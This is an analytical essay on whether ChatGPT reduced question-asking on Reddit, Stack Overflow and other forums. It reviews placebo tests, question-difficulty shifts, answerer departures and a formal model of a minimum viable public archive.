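Hazem Ibrahim and Yasir Zaki suspected that online communities diverge over time even when no event affects them, and that earlier researchers had mistaken some of this divergence for an effect of AI. In *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, they sorted Reddit communities by the kind of reply that would satisfy a poster.

The study compared 26 informational communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, with 90 hobby communities, such as r/knitting and r/houseplants. A model could supply the answer directly in the informational communities, whereas people in the hobby communities mostly post projects, photos and chat. The study also looked at 29 support communities, where people want someone to listen, and six curiosity communities, such as r/explainlikeimfive.

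To remove seasonal swings, the study compared each community's monthly posts from December 2021 to May 2022 with those from the same six months a year later. Monthly posts in informational communities rose 5.1% relative to those in hobby communities. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3.4% to a rise of about 14%, so the result is compatible with no change, but not with the falls of 8% or more that earlier studies reported.

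Ibrahim and Zaki then repeated the whole analysis at 66 earlier dates, going back to January 2017, as if ChatGPT had come out on each of them. A reliable method should show almost no effect at these placebo dates. For informational communities, the average effect was close to zero.

Posts in the curiosity communities fell by 18.3% relative to the hobby communities after ChatGPT's release (p = 0.002). But they had also fallen at every one of the 66 placebo dates, by an average of about 18%, so these communities were losing posts just as quickly for years before ChatGPT existed. The drop after its release is therefore not good evidence that people took idle questions to a model.

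The placebo dates also give some reason for caution about the main result. For informational communities, the false effects ranged from a fall of about 12% to a rise of about 10%, although the 66 dates amount to far fewer independent tests because neighbouring dates share most of their data. The claim to have ruled out any fall above 3.4% looks optimistic. Before they saw the results, the researchers had calculated that their method could reliably detect only falls of about 14% or more, though a fall of 25% would have stood out clearly.

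Steady numbers could also hide a loss of human askers if AI-written posts had replaced theirs. Ibrahim and Zaki checked 274,411 posts from before ChatGPT and from 2024–25 with Fast-DetectGPT, a program that scores how closely a text follows a language model's predictions. They compared how the average score changed in each group, which cancels any constant bias in the detector, and did not label individual posts. To estimate the share of AI-written posts from these scores, they had four models write posts to match 300 real ones from before ChatGPT and scored the results.

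The share of AI-written posts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points more in informational communities than in hobby ones. That difference would have to be 5.1 points for AI-written posts to hide even an 8.3% fall. In three of the four models, the margin of error includes differences above 5.1 points, so a hidden fall is unlikely but possible.

They found no such rise in 223,775 comments. This evidence is weaker because neither of their two detectors could reliably recognise comments by two of the four models.

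### What the placebo dates do to earlier estimates

| Study | Community | Comparison | Change after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Stack Overflow, questions and answers | Four other question-and-answer sites | 15% fall on average, 25% by late April 2023 |
| Xue and colleagues | Stack Overflow | Within Stack Overflow | 14% fall on average |
| Burtch and colleagues | Stack Overflow, 50 topics | Same topics a year earlier | Marked fall in questions |
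| Burtch and colleagues | Reddit developer communities | Same communities a year earlier | No detectable fall |
| Gao and Hahn | 17 Reddit advice communities | Same communities a year earlier | 8.3% fall |
| Ibrahim and Zaki | 26 informational Reddit communities | 90 hobby communities in the same months | 5.1% rise, compatible with no change |

Ibrahim and Zaki's findings cast the most doubt on Gao and Hahn's estimate of 8.3%. Both pairs studied the same kind of Reddit community, and 8.3% is within the range of false effects that Ibrahim and Zaki found for dates before ChatGPT existed.

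Their criticism of the Stack Overflow studies is less convincing. They write that no earlier study used a comparison group, from the same months, that AI couldn't easily replace, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues tried to do this by choosing sites where ChatGPT was hard to reach or bad at the subject. That comparison is weaker because the sites have different owners, languages and subjects, and because del Rio-Chanona and colleagues didn't test the method at a long series of false dates.

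Ibrahim and Zaki also object that comparing a community with itself a year earlier leaves long-running trends in the estimate. In Burtch and colleagues' design, a steady trend would mostly cancel out because it would appear in both winters, but a decline that was already speeding up would not.

The placebo dates also come from Reddit, so they can't show how much Stack Overflow would have drifted without AI. Ibrahim and Zaki think their result differs from the falls on Stack Overflow because the platforms differ, and that the two findings don't contradict each other. Even the curiosity communities' drift of 18% a year is much smaller than the later falls on Stack Overflow.

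### Why early 2023 cannot settle the present

Almost all these estimates use data that ends by May 2023, so they exclude the moderator strike that began in June, but also most of the fall in question numbers. Stack Overflow received 788,512 questions in 2023, 398,648 in 2024 and 108,981 in 2025, according to PPC Land.

Far fewer programmers used AI then. The share of developers using AI tools in their work rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The models were also much worse. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues could use mathematics sites as a nearly unaffected comparison group because ChatGPT was bad at maths. Those sites would be a poor comparison group now that models prove research-level results.

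The evidence that AI caused most of the later fall is strong but circumstantial. The fall sped up when ChatGPT arrived, was steepest where models had the most code to learn from, and continued as more developers adopted AI. Poleg warns against attributing all of it to AI, since the strike and the changes in AI policy also affected question numbers. The decline may also have reinforced itself, because a site with fewer answerers is a worse place to ask. In that case, AI could have started a decline that would now continue without it, and a single percentage for AI's share would mean little.

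Ibrahim and Zaki also compared Reddit posts from January 2021 to November 2022 with those from January 2024 to November 2025, using the 24 informational communities with complete records. Posts in these communities rose by 24% relative to the hobby communities. The researchers rightly don't attribute the rise to ChatGPT. Google signed a licensing deal with Reddit in February 2024, and three months later it began rolling out AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results. These changes may have sent some people to Reddit and kept others away. Ibrahim and Zaki could also run only one placebo comparison of this length, and subtracting its result reduces the rise to about 13%.

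A large loss of questions is still hard to reconcile with these numbers. AI-written posts and visitors from search would together have had to increase the number of posts by about a third to hide a fall of 8.3%. The AI-text check found nothing close to that.

### Which communities lost questions

Of the communities studied, only Stack Overflow has good evidence of a fall that began with ChatGPT. Reddit's curiosity communities also shrank, but they had been shrinking at the same rate for years. Reddit's informational communities held steady in early 2023 and were busier by 2024–25. Its developer communities showed no fall up to March 2023.

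Subject matter alone may not explain the difference, because Ibrahim and Zaki's informational group includes r/learnpython, r/learnprogramming and r/AskProgramming, where people ask much the same things as on Stack Overflow. But the study gives no separate result for these communities, so growth in communities about tax or home repair could hide a fall in them.

Burtch and colleagues think Reddit's stronger social ties protected it. That may be part of the reason, but the informational group also includes r/excel and r/tax, where most people presumably want a formula or a rule rather than social contact. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that Stack Overflow's strict posting rules lead people with borderline questions to ask a model instead. This fits the site's history of closing questions as duplicates, which a model doesn't do. Neither team tested its explanation directly.

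If strict rules and purely factual answers made Stack Overflow vulnerable, other sites with those features are likely to lose questions too, and looser discussion forums are likely to lose fewer. The evidence supports little beyond this. Ibrahim and Zaki left out non-English communities and those with fewer than about 100 posts a month. None of these studies covers mailing lists or Discord servers, so the volunteers on OpenStack's list can't use them to tell how many questions that would have come to the list now go to an AI model.

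## Which questions still reach people

Suppose a forum's members have 1,000 questions in a month, 850 routine and 150 hard. They always ask a model first and post a question only if the model's answer doesn't satisfy them. The model's answers satisfy them on 95% of the routine questions and 60% of the hard ones.

| Kind of question | Asked | Model satisfies the asker | Posted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 850 | 807.5 | 42.5 |
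| Hard | 150 | 90 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 897.5 | 102.5 |

A regular would notice that the forum's questions had become much harder, because hard ones now make up 59% of those posted instead of 15%. But the number of hard questions has fallen from 150 to 60. This change in the mix, called a composition effect, happens because askers settle some kinds of questions before posting.

The mix of hard and routine questions that people post depends only on the original mix and on how often the model fails to answer each kind. The model fails on 40% of hard questions and 5% of routine ones, so a hard question is eight times as likely to be posted as a routine one. With 150 hard questions for every 850 routine ones originally, the odds that a posted question is hard are (150/850) × (0.40/0.05) ≈ 1.41, so about 59% of posted questions are hard.

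If a better model cut those failure rates to 10% and 1.25%, the share of hard questions would stay at 59%, but people would post only about 26 questions. If the model satisfied 95% of askers for both kinds of question, the share would drop back to 15%, with 50 questions posted. The share alone doesn't show how many hard questions people still post, and it could fall again as models get better at hard problems.

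After asking a model, people take their question to the forum if they distrust the answer or can't follow it, even when it is correct. They don't post the question if they believe the answer, even when it is wrong.

### Five years of Python questions

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of change on Stack Overflow. They sampled 30 questions a day about Python from November 2020 to November 2025, 54,600 in all, and used a model to classify them as basic, intermediate or advanced.

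Basic questions fell from an average of about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years after its release. Intermediate questions fell from 53% to 35%, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%.

The researchers also ranked the tags on questions by how often people had used them before ChatGPT. A model has probably seen more training text about the common ones. Among the most common fifth of tags, the shares of basic and intermediate questions began falling faster after ChatGPT's release, by 0.13 and 0.14 percentage points a week. Among the rarest fifth, the estimates were 0.11 and 0.09 points, too uncertain to distinguish from no change. Han and colleagues conclude that the loss of easy questions is concentrated in subjects with plenty of earlier data.

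That test is weaker than it seems, because 0.11 is close to 0.13. The rarest fifth of tags account for only about 0.2% of all tag use, so the uncertainty may come from having few questions. The comparison between programming languages is more convincing. Question numbers fell in all 30 languages studied and tended to fall faster in languages that previously had more questions, although the earlier question count explains only about a quarter of the variation.

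### The labels behind the shares

To check the model's labels, four trained people classified 324 questions by the same rubric. All four agreed on only 124, and the researchers used those, presumably the clearest cases, as the standard. The check leaves out the other 200, so it doesn't show how well the model handles borderline questions.

Errors on borderline questions matter more if they changed over the five years. They may have, because posts grew longer and a model might misclassify a long, well-documented question as advanced. A second model produced a similar pattern, but it could have made the same error.

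The team also measured cyclomatic complexity, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. It counts the decision points in code, such as loops and if-statements. Across 13 languages, the code in questions was about 4.9% more complex by the end of the study than expected from the earlier trend. This supports the direction of the change, but the rise is small compared with the other measure, a share that more than tripled. The two measures needn't match, because simple code can run into an obscure fault in someone else's software.

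The last weeks of the sample may also be less reliable. By December 2025 Stack Overflow was receiving about 130 questions a day on all subjects, so there may not have been 30 new Python questions to sample each day. The three final shares also add up to only about 96%, with no explanation in the article.

### Did hard questions persist?

Han and colleagues write that easy knowledge erodes first "while more complex, less common knowledge persists". One can convert their shares into question counts using the site's monthly totals, which fell from 109,120 in November 2022 to 4,166 in December 2025.

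| Difficulty | November 2022 | December 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | about 36,600 | about 280 | 99% |
| Intermediate | about 58,200 | about 1,460 | 97% |
| Advanced | about 16,400 | about 2,200 | 86% |

These figures are only illustrative, because they combine shares from Python questions with totals for the whole site. The earlier basic and intermediate shares are also two-year averages, so the sum of the first column is slightly too high.

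But regardless of these details, most advanced questions have disappeared too, even though their share of posts grew 3.6-fold. That growth could have offset a fall of up to 72% in total questions, but the site's total fell by 96%, and Han and colleagues report that Python's decline was relatively large.

It isn't clear that models answered the missing 14,000 or so questions. Some askers may have given up on a site with fewer people left to reply, and some problems may no longer come up because a coding assistant avoids them.

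### Longer questions and unusual combinations

Questions began to change within months of ChatGPT's release. Gallea (2023), in *From Mundane to Meaningful*, found that they became fewer, better documented and more complex. Helic and Santos (2025), in *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet*, compared the year to May 2023 with the year before and found that the average question held steady at about 39 lines until the release, then grew to about 43.5 in the six months after it. Code examples also grew longer.

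Helic and Santos also measured the difficulty of Stack Overflow questions, using a program they trained on LeetCode, a site of practice problems already marked easy, medium or hard. Questions shifted from easy to medium, with no clear trend in hard ones. The shift was small, between 4% and 11% of a standard deviation in the three largest subject groups by May 2023.

The program was very accurate on LeetCode entries it had not trained on, but that result probably overstates its accuracy. Each problem appeared up to four times, with solutions in different languages, so the program may have trained on the Python version of a problem and then been tested on the Java version. LeetCode's hard problems are puzzles about algorithms, while a hard question on Stack Overflow is often about two pieces of software that won't work together. This difference may partly explain why Helic and Santos saw no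 rise in hard questions while Han and colleagues saw a large rise in advanced ones. The other likely reason is that the earlier study covers only six months of ChatGPT.

Neha Sharma and Simin Li classified questions by novelty rather than difficulty, counting a question as novel if its tags had never appeared together before. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month. Novel questions reached 40.9% of all posts within seven months.

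So for a while the number of unusual questions rose, as well as their share. That rise can't have lasted, because an increase of 1,700 that amounts to 3.9% implies about 43,000 novel questions a month beforehand, roughly ten times as many as the whole site received in December 2025. An unusual combination of tags also doesn't guarantee a difficult question, since a beginner can combine two new tools as easily as an expert can.

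New subjects seem to interest the site's regular answerers most. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* found that tags created after ChatGPT's release appeared in 3.3% of questions from people who had mainly answered before, and in 1.9% from people who had mainly asked. The researchers write that answerers "increasingly" asked about novel topics, but these figures can't show an increase since the release because the tags didn't exist before it.

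Models seem to displace good questions as well as poor ones. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* found no significant change in the votes that posts typically received in early 2023, and INET Oxford's *New study reveals impact of ChatGPT on public knowledge sharing* concludes that models were displacing both low- and high-quality posts. An easy question can still be a good one, since thousands of later readers may need the answer.

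### Other communities

Subject matter has changed less on Ethereum Stack Exchange, a more specialised site for people who write programs for the Ethereum blockchain. The site received 8,316 questions in 2022 and 873 in 2025, a fall of almost 90%. *What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (Abdelaziz, 2026) sorts all 54,637 questions from 2016 to 2025 into 22 topics, using labels assigned by a model, with disputed labels checked by hand.

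No major topic's share of questions changed by more than about two percentage points between the years up to 2022 and the years after. The share about Ethereum's main programming language fell by 2.0 points, while the share about user experience rose by 2.1 and the share about security rose by 0.3. The proportion of questions with an accepted answer fell by 9.40 points, and Abdelaziz calculates it would have fallen by 9.32 if the mix of topics had stayed the same.

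However, the topic labels don't measure difficulty. A beginner's question about a loop and an expert's question about the compiler can have the same label, so Ethereum's questions may have become harder within each topic. Still, the results show that a site can lose most of its questions without its remaining members moving to more specialised subjects.

Studies also disagree about whether beginners have left. Sanatizadeh, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Engagement or entanglement?* that questions on a leading question-and-answer community became better and more complex, and that people with less expertise asked fewer questions. Posts fell most in technology. On the Ethereum site, by contrast, a larger share of recent askers than of earlier ones have few reputation points. Part of that difference is probably an artefact, because Abdelaziz had reputation scores only from the date the data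 were exported, when people who first asked in 2025 had had little time to earn points.

Outside programming, researchers have mostly counted posts without sorting them by difficulty. For example, *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* found steady numbers of posts in Reddit's advice communities. Members of the forum for the Julia programming language have wondered whether models reduced the number of basic questions there. One member posted weekly totals in *Do LLMs (chatGPT) help in reducing basic questions happening in discourse (slack)?*, but totals don't show whether basic questions in particular declined.

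In mathematics, the harder questions may also stop reaching people. ChatGPT was weak at the subject in early 2023, but in August 2026 *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) described models that refute long-standing conjectures and solve long-open problems for a few thousand dollars.

At a workshop in Leipzig in May 2026, mathematicians tried to write research-level questions that models could not solve. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that exercises based on published research are no longer very informative about the best models. No model solved four of the questions in one round, but weaker models had solved two of those four in an earlier round, when they were allowed 20 attempts each. Someone who asks a model repeatedly might therefore settle a question that others would post after one failure, but they would have to recognise which answer was right.

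If models satisfy nearly everyone who has a hard but well-defined question, difficulty will no longer be the reason people post questions on a mathematics forum. In the worked case, the share of hard questions then drops back to 15%. People might still post to ask why a result is true or whether it matters. Collas argues that theorems and proofs were always a by-product of mathematics and that human understanding is its real product.

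In October 2026 OpenAI announced that the Partition Principle does not imply the Axiom of Choice, which settled a problem that the set theorist Asaf Karagila is known for working on. Karagila also mentions on a blog having no intention of reading a proof that ChatGPT wrote in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs (Karagila, 2026, *Blog posts from 2026*). Some readers objected, but a computer-checked proof can still leave a mathematician with questions for other people. It is unknown whether mathematicians now post such questions more often, since nobody in these accounts counted forum posts.

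### Naive and repeated questions

The beginner's question in Skeet's example was more reasonable than it looked, even though the random-number generator wasn't broken. The generator takes its seed from the clock by default, so several generators created in quick succession can get the same seed and produce the same numbers. Experienced programmers create one generator and reuse it, and have probably stopped noticing the problem.

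If enough beginners post this question, the designers have a reason to change the default. They may never hear about the problem when a model fixes each beginner's program privately. They are even less likely to hear about it when a coding assistant avoids the problem from the start, because beginners then never run into it.

Repeated questions can also point to a fault in the documentation. If ten people misread the same page in the same way, that is good evidence that the page is unclear, which was one of the old arguments for answering in public. Abdelaziz uses the Ethereum questions in this way. Posts record the problems that stopped developers, while surveys and interviews record what developers say about a theme a researcher picked. Security dominates public discussion of Ethereum but accounts for only 3.3% of the topic labels. Deployment and tooling account for 16.2%, and people who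 asked about them typically waited 5.7 hours for a first answer, compared with 2.0 hours for questions about the main language.

This evidence is becoming sparse. There were only 873 questions in 2025, so a topic with about 3% of the labels would have had a few dozen.

The questions that still reach people can also mislead maintainers about which problems are most common. Suppose an installation page confuses 200 people and a rare crash affects 40. A model satisfies 95% of the first group and half of the second, so the maintainers see 10 posts about the installation page and 20 about the crash. They would reasonably fix the crash first, although the installation page affects five times as many people. The AI company's logs may contain the other 190 installation questions, but the maintainers can't read them.

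None of these studies measured how often a naive or repeated question led to a better default or a clearer page. Most repeats after the first few probably taught the experts nothing, and answering them took time that volunteers could have spent fixing the underlying problem. A project could recover some of the lost information by watching new users install the software, for example, but it would have to do this deliberately, whereas the forum provided the information as a by-product of answering questions.

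### Questions with a wrong assumption

Some questions are easy to answer but shouldn't be answered as asked. Suppose the beginner has worked out that the clock is involved and asks how to make the program pause for a few milliseconds between generators. A model could explain how to add the pause. The numbers would then differ and the beginner would be satisfied, but the program would be slower than necessary. An expert would probably ask why the program creates so many generators.

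The beginner never posts this question because the workaround works. If the beginner had asked how to reset the seed before each number, the numbers would have kept repeating, and the question might have reached the forum. When people ask a model first, wrong assumptions that cause a visible failure can still reach the forum, but those that produce a tolerable result do not.

A good model might correct the beginner's assumption itself, especially if it can see the code. The Leipzig workshop offers some indirect evidence that models can find faults in questions. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* reports that the organisers had a model review the mathematicians' submissions and compared the expected answers with the models' own solutions, which led them to correct several questions and remove three. Researchers wrote those questions, so the mistakes can't have been obvious.

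But the organisers were looking for faults, while a beginner who asks for a pause just wants the pause. A model that can find a mistake when asked for a review may still miss it, or work around it without mentioning it, when asked for an answer.

A direct test would give models only the opening posts of forum threads in which experts rejected the asker's assumption, then count how often the models' answers reject it too. The threads would have to be newer than the models' training data, or the models might reproduce the experts' replies. Stack Overflow is down to about 1,000 questions a month, so suitable threads are getting hard to find.

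## Who answers, and what happens to the public archive

An expert who no longer has to explain every week why random numbers repeat could spend that time on harder questions. Xue and colleagues found that the questions left on Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release were more complex and better on average. Simon Business School's *Jinyang Zheng co-authors paper in Information Systems Research* concludes that such communities are becoming smaller, more specialised and more expert. Askers benefit only if the experts stay to answer, but experts use AI too and may spend the time it saves on their own work.

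### Three effects on the share of questions answered

*When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation* (Sun, 2026) combines these possibilities in a formal model. In each period, everyone in a community faces one problem in their own work. Some problems are routine and others are new, and only answers to new ones add to the archive. People first try to solve the problem privately, with AI or a search engine. If that fails, they post it when the chance of an answer times its value to them exceeds the trouble of posting.

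The same people can volunteer to answer, and they do so if they expect to gain more from it than from their own work. Each volunteer gets at most one question per period and answers it if the effort it takes is no greater than

β × (share of new problems among posted questions) + u − C(K)

K is the size of the archive. C(K) is the basic effort needed to answer, which falls as the archive grows because volunteers have more to build on. The personal reward for answering, such as enjoyment or reputation, is u, and β is how much a volunteer cares about adding to the archive.

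When a site has fewer volunteers than questions, the share of questions answered is

s = (V / Q) × F

where V is the number of volunteers, Q is the number of posted questions and F is the chance that a volunteer answers the question they get.

AI changes all three. It solves routine problems more often than new ones, so the composition effect makes the posted mix richer in new problems and F rises. People post less, so Q falls and each remaining question is more likely to reach a volunteer. But V also falls, because AI makes people's own work more rewarding. Sun's Proposition 1 states that the share answered falls when

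(V after / V before) × (F after / F before) < Q after / Q before

Suppose a forum's monthly questions fall from 1,000 to 400, and volunteers become more willing to answer the ones they get.

| | Before AI | After, 300 volunteers left | After, 120 volunteers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions posted | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| New problems among them | 300 | 240 | 240 |
| Volunteers | 500 | 300 | 120 |
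| Chance that a volunteer answers | 60% | 75% | 75% |
| Share of questions answered | 30% | 56% | 22.5% |
| New problems answered | 90 | 135 | 54 |

If 300 of the original 500 volunteers stay, the forum answers more new problems than before, even though people post fewer of them. The share answered falls only if fewer than 160 volunteers stay. So experts freed from routine questions could serve everyone better, provided enough of them stay.

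Some of the assumptions behind this favour the optimists. A richer mix motivates volunteers only if they care about the archive. If they answer only for reputation, β is zero and the mix makes no difference. Sun also assumes that a new problem takes no more effort to answer than a routine one. If it takes more, F could fall as the questions get harder.

Other assumptions favour the pessimists. Sun assumes that the number of volunteers falls, because AI raises the value of their own work. But in the same equations, a richer mix makes volunteering more rewarding, so the number could rise if that effect outweighed the first.

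The formal model also can't show whether the remaining answers get worse. In the model, the most able people leave first because they gain the most from their own work, but everyone who stays is equally good at answering. Sun acknowledges this limit.

### The minimum viable archive

An archive loses value as software changes, links break and old answers become harder to find. If it loses a fraction λ of its value each period, its size in the next period is

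K next = (1 − λ) × K + q × s

where q is the number of new problems people post. The archive holds steady when the answers to new problems exactly replace what it loses. Sun's Proposition 2 says that if AI reduces q × s at the size where the archive used to hold steady, there is a smaller size at which it can hold steady instead.

According to Proposition 3, the archive has at least two such balance points. The lower one is the minimum viable archive. Below it, volunteers have so little to build on that answering takes too much effort. Few questions get answers, people stop posting, and the archive shrinks towards nothing. Above it, the archive can grow until it reaches the upper balance point. Growth stops there because a richer archive also improves AI tools, so people post fewer questions and volunteers gain more from their own work.

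Sun illustrates this with a hypothetical example in which 40% of problems are routine and the archive loses 15% of its value each period. Without AI, the minimum viable archive is 0.14 and the archive settles at 2.64, in arbitrary units. With AI, the minimum is 0.15 and the archive settles at 1.55. AI makes the settled archive about 41% smaller but barely raises the minimum below which it collapses, and the smaller archive would still have to lose about 90% of its value to reach that point. Sun did not estimate the minimum for any real site, so the example doesn't show that Stack Overflow is close to it.

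In Sun's example, the archive shrinks because people post about 40% fewer new problems, not because there are too few volunteers. Solving Sun's equations at the archive's two settled sizes shows that everyone volunteers without AI and about 55% do with it, but volunteers still outnumber questions. The site answers about 89% of questions without AI and 87% with it.

Sun's sensitivity tests fit this reading. The settled size stays at 1.55 when Sun varies how strongly the archive raises the value of volunteers' own work, but it ranges from 2.07 to 1.25 when Sun varies how quickly AI gets better at new problems as the archive grows.

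Sun expects communities with a larger share of routine questions, such as Stack Overflow, to lose more than those with a smaller share, such as MathOverflow. A small share protects a community less if AI can also solve its new problems, as it increasingly can in research mathematics. The prediction also depends on the same people asking and answering. Where students ask and professors answer, AI could replace most questions without saving the professors much time.

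### Longer waits on Ethereum Stack Exchange

The formal model provides a test for whether a site has lost too many volunteers. When a site that is already short of volunteers gets fewer questions, they should be able to answer a larger share of them. If that share falls along with the number of questions, the number of volunteers must have fallen faster. Sun calls it an open question whether this happened on Stack Overflow, but Abdelaziz measured it on Ethereum Stack Exchange.

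| Year | Questions | Share answered | Median wait for a first answer | Accepted answers by users with 10,000+ reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 4,014 | 87.5% | 2.32 hours | 48.5% |
| 2020 | 3,742 | 78.7% | 2.64 hours | 53.5% |
| 2022 | 8,316 | 81.9% | 3.35 hours | 10.9% |
| 2024 | 2,411 | 79.8% | 8.43 hours | 9.0% |
| 2025 | 873 | 69.0% | 12.83 hours | 23.6% |

Fewer questions clearly didn't bring faster answers. The median wait rose every year after 2022, and it leaves out questions that nobody answered.

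The share of questions answered is less conclusive. In 2024 it was only about two percentage points below its 2022 level and higher than in 2021, when a surge of questions pushed it down to 74.9%. The evidence that volunteers left faster than questions declined therefore comes mostly from 2025, when the site received only 873 questions.

AI can't have caused most of the loss of experts, because most of it happened before ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022. Users with at least 10,000 reputation points wrote over half of the accepted answers in 2020 but about a ninth in 2022. Their share partly recovered in 2025, though that year had only 212 accepted answers. The reputation scores date from the data export, which makes recent answerers look less experienced. That can't explain the whole drop, because the typical answerer's reputation peaked in 2020 rather than in the earliest years.

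Falling cryptocurrency prices could also explain the drop in questions on Ethereum's site. Yearly questions fell 64% between 2018 and 2020, during one price slump, and another slump in 2022–2023 coincided with ChatGPT's arrival. Abdelaziz concludes that the site's records alone can't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of prices.

The mix of askers also changed. Users with fewer than 100 reputation points posted 41.0% of questions before 2023 and 65.8% afterwards. About one in five of their questions never gets an answer, compared with one in ten from the most established users. If the mix had stayed the same, the share of all questions with an accepted answer would have fallen by about 4 points instead of 9.5. Some of the fall is an artefact of the export date. Askers may also leave a good answer unaccepted if they solved the problem elsewhere and never came back.

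### Fewer answers from the people who answered most

*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* separates Stack Overflow users who mostly asked questions from those who mostly answered them. Kim and colleagues classified users by their posts in the year before ChatGPT's release. Users with at least ten posts counted as answerers if 80% or more of those posts were answers, and as askers if 80% or more were questions. This gave 20,650 answerers and 11,324 askers. About 95% of users had posted too little to classify.

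The researchers used an interrupted time series analysis, which projects the earlier trend forward and measures how far later data depart from it. The answerers initially averaged about 3.8 answers each per week. That average dropped by about 0.2 when ChatGPT came out and then kept falling. By the end of the following year, it was roughly a quarter below the projected trend.

Over the same year, askers became slightly more likely to accept answers from this group. The group's acceptance rate started at about 40% and rose by about 2 percentage points at ChatGPT's release. This is the best evidence here that experienced answerers did better with the questions that remained, but the gain was too small to make up for the lost answers. The increase may also reflect weaker competition or the departure of the group's less successful members.

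Askers seemed to do the opposite, posting an average of about 0.18 more answers each, up from 1.1. Their answers also became slightly more similar to those GPT-3.5 gave to the same questions, while the similarity barely changed for established answerers. The acceptance rate for askers' answers fell by 2 points from about 34% and continued to decline.

The number of askers who also answered questions fell by more than half after ChatGPT's release. Of those who had answered before, 4,506 stopped and 2,802 continued at almost exactly the same rate, from 2.77 answers each to 2.75. Only 611 askers started answering. The average rose largely because the people who stopped had been answering least. The researchers write that askers "shifted from asking questions to producing answers", which makes it sound as if more people changed roles than did.

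Kim and colleagues tested some explanations for the askers' lower acceptance rate. Askers hadn't moved to harder questions more than established answerers had, and they faced fewer competing answers than before. Their answers may instead have contained more mistakes, or people may have come to prefer established names.

The data end in November 2023, so they cover the moderators' strike and Stack Overflow's ban on AI answers, which experienced users may have followed more closely. The drop when ChatGPT came out predates the strike, but the later decline could be partly a protest against the company.

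### Why experienced answerers leave

Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Less established users tended to leave first, but high-reputation users began leaving faster until the gap closed. Ching attributes this to "signal compression": when anyone can produce an expert-looking answer in seconds, real expertise is harder to notice and experts feel less valued (InfrastructureNews, 2026).

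Sun instead suggests that experts leave because AI makes their own work more rewarding. If so, better recognition may not do much to keep them in the community, though it should help if they leave because nobody notices them.

Acceptance rates on Stack Overflow are some evidence against signal compression. The gap in acceptance rates between established answerers and askers widened from about 6 points to about 10 when ChatGPT came out, so people choosing an answer could apparently still tell the two groups apart, or at least trusted familiar names more. Experts might still feel overlooked, since acceptance reflects the choice of one asker rather than the wider audience.

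The timing also fits poorly with Ching's explanation, because InfrastructureNews dates the faster departures to 2022 and ChatGPT wasn't released until 30 November that year. Earlier coding assistants may have contributed, as may the growing distrust of the company that later led to the strike.

Experts have left different sites at different rates. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange communities in which committed regulars participated about as much as before, but far fewer newcomers stayed. A community can therefore keep its experts for now but run short later, when some retire and nobody has replaced them.

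Fewer volunteers might be enough if AI helped each of them answer more questions. Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu found that Stack Overflow users who wrote answers with AI gave almost 17% more answers a day than those who didn't. *Using AI tools empowers and burdens users in online Q&A communities* (Alsup, 2025) reports that the AI users' answers were also about 23% shorter and easier to read. Sun's formal model leaves out this benefit because it assumes that each volunteer handles at most one question per period, however good their tools are.

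A 17% gain would make up for losing about one volunteer in seven, but not for losing roughly a quarter of established answerers' output. Shan and Qiu also found that people who relied heavily on AI took part less, which they attribute to the mental effort of checking and reworking its output. They measured the number, length and readability of answers, but not whether the answers were correct. Stack Overflow's ban also prevents volunteers from openly using AI this way.

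### What a private log leaves out

Huxiu suggests that knowledge no longer posted to forums may end up in official documentation, AI companies' private logs or individuals' own writing. Sun points out that volunteers who leave a site may keep producing knowledge at work or in academic research, so a loss for the site is not necessarily a loss for society.

Documentation and code repositories are the best substitutes, because anyone can read them. A programmer who reports a bug to an open-source project still starts a public discussion, and the fix reaches everyone who updates the software. But documentation mostly covers the uses its writers expected, and code often contains a solution without describing the problem. The beginner's corrected program may well end up in a public repository, with one random-number generator where there used to be several, but a reader couldn't tell that the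 earlier version repeated its numbers.

The AI company's log may contain the whole explanation, and later users could get a better answer if the company trains its next model on that conversation. But another beginner can't find the conversation through a search engine, and an expert can't add that the advice is wrong for a newer version of the language. The log also may not show whether the fix worked, since a satisfied beginner has little reason to return and say so.

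Other organisations lose access too. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* notes that many websites use open archives to add information to their own services. Contributors also lose a chance to show their skills and build a reputation when problems are solved in private chats.

Sun proposes publishing some of these private solutions. If people solve p new problems privately with AI each period and a fraction η of the solutions reach the archive, the archive gains η × p solutions per period on top of the forum's own answers. In the numerical example, if more than about 51% were published, the archive would no longer have a minimum viable size, so even a very small one could recover (Proposition 4). Publishing solutions would not bring back volunteers, who would still be needed for questions that AI can't solve.

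If a model searches Stack Overflow, finds no answer and then solves the problem, it could invite the user to post the solution. Sun lists the likely problems, including leaks of private information or company secrets, and unfiltered AI text that makes the archive worse. Stack Overflow also bans AI-generated answers, so users would have to test the solution and write it up themselves, and probably far fewer than 51% would do that.

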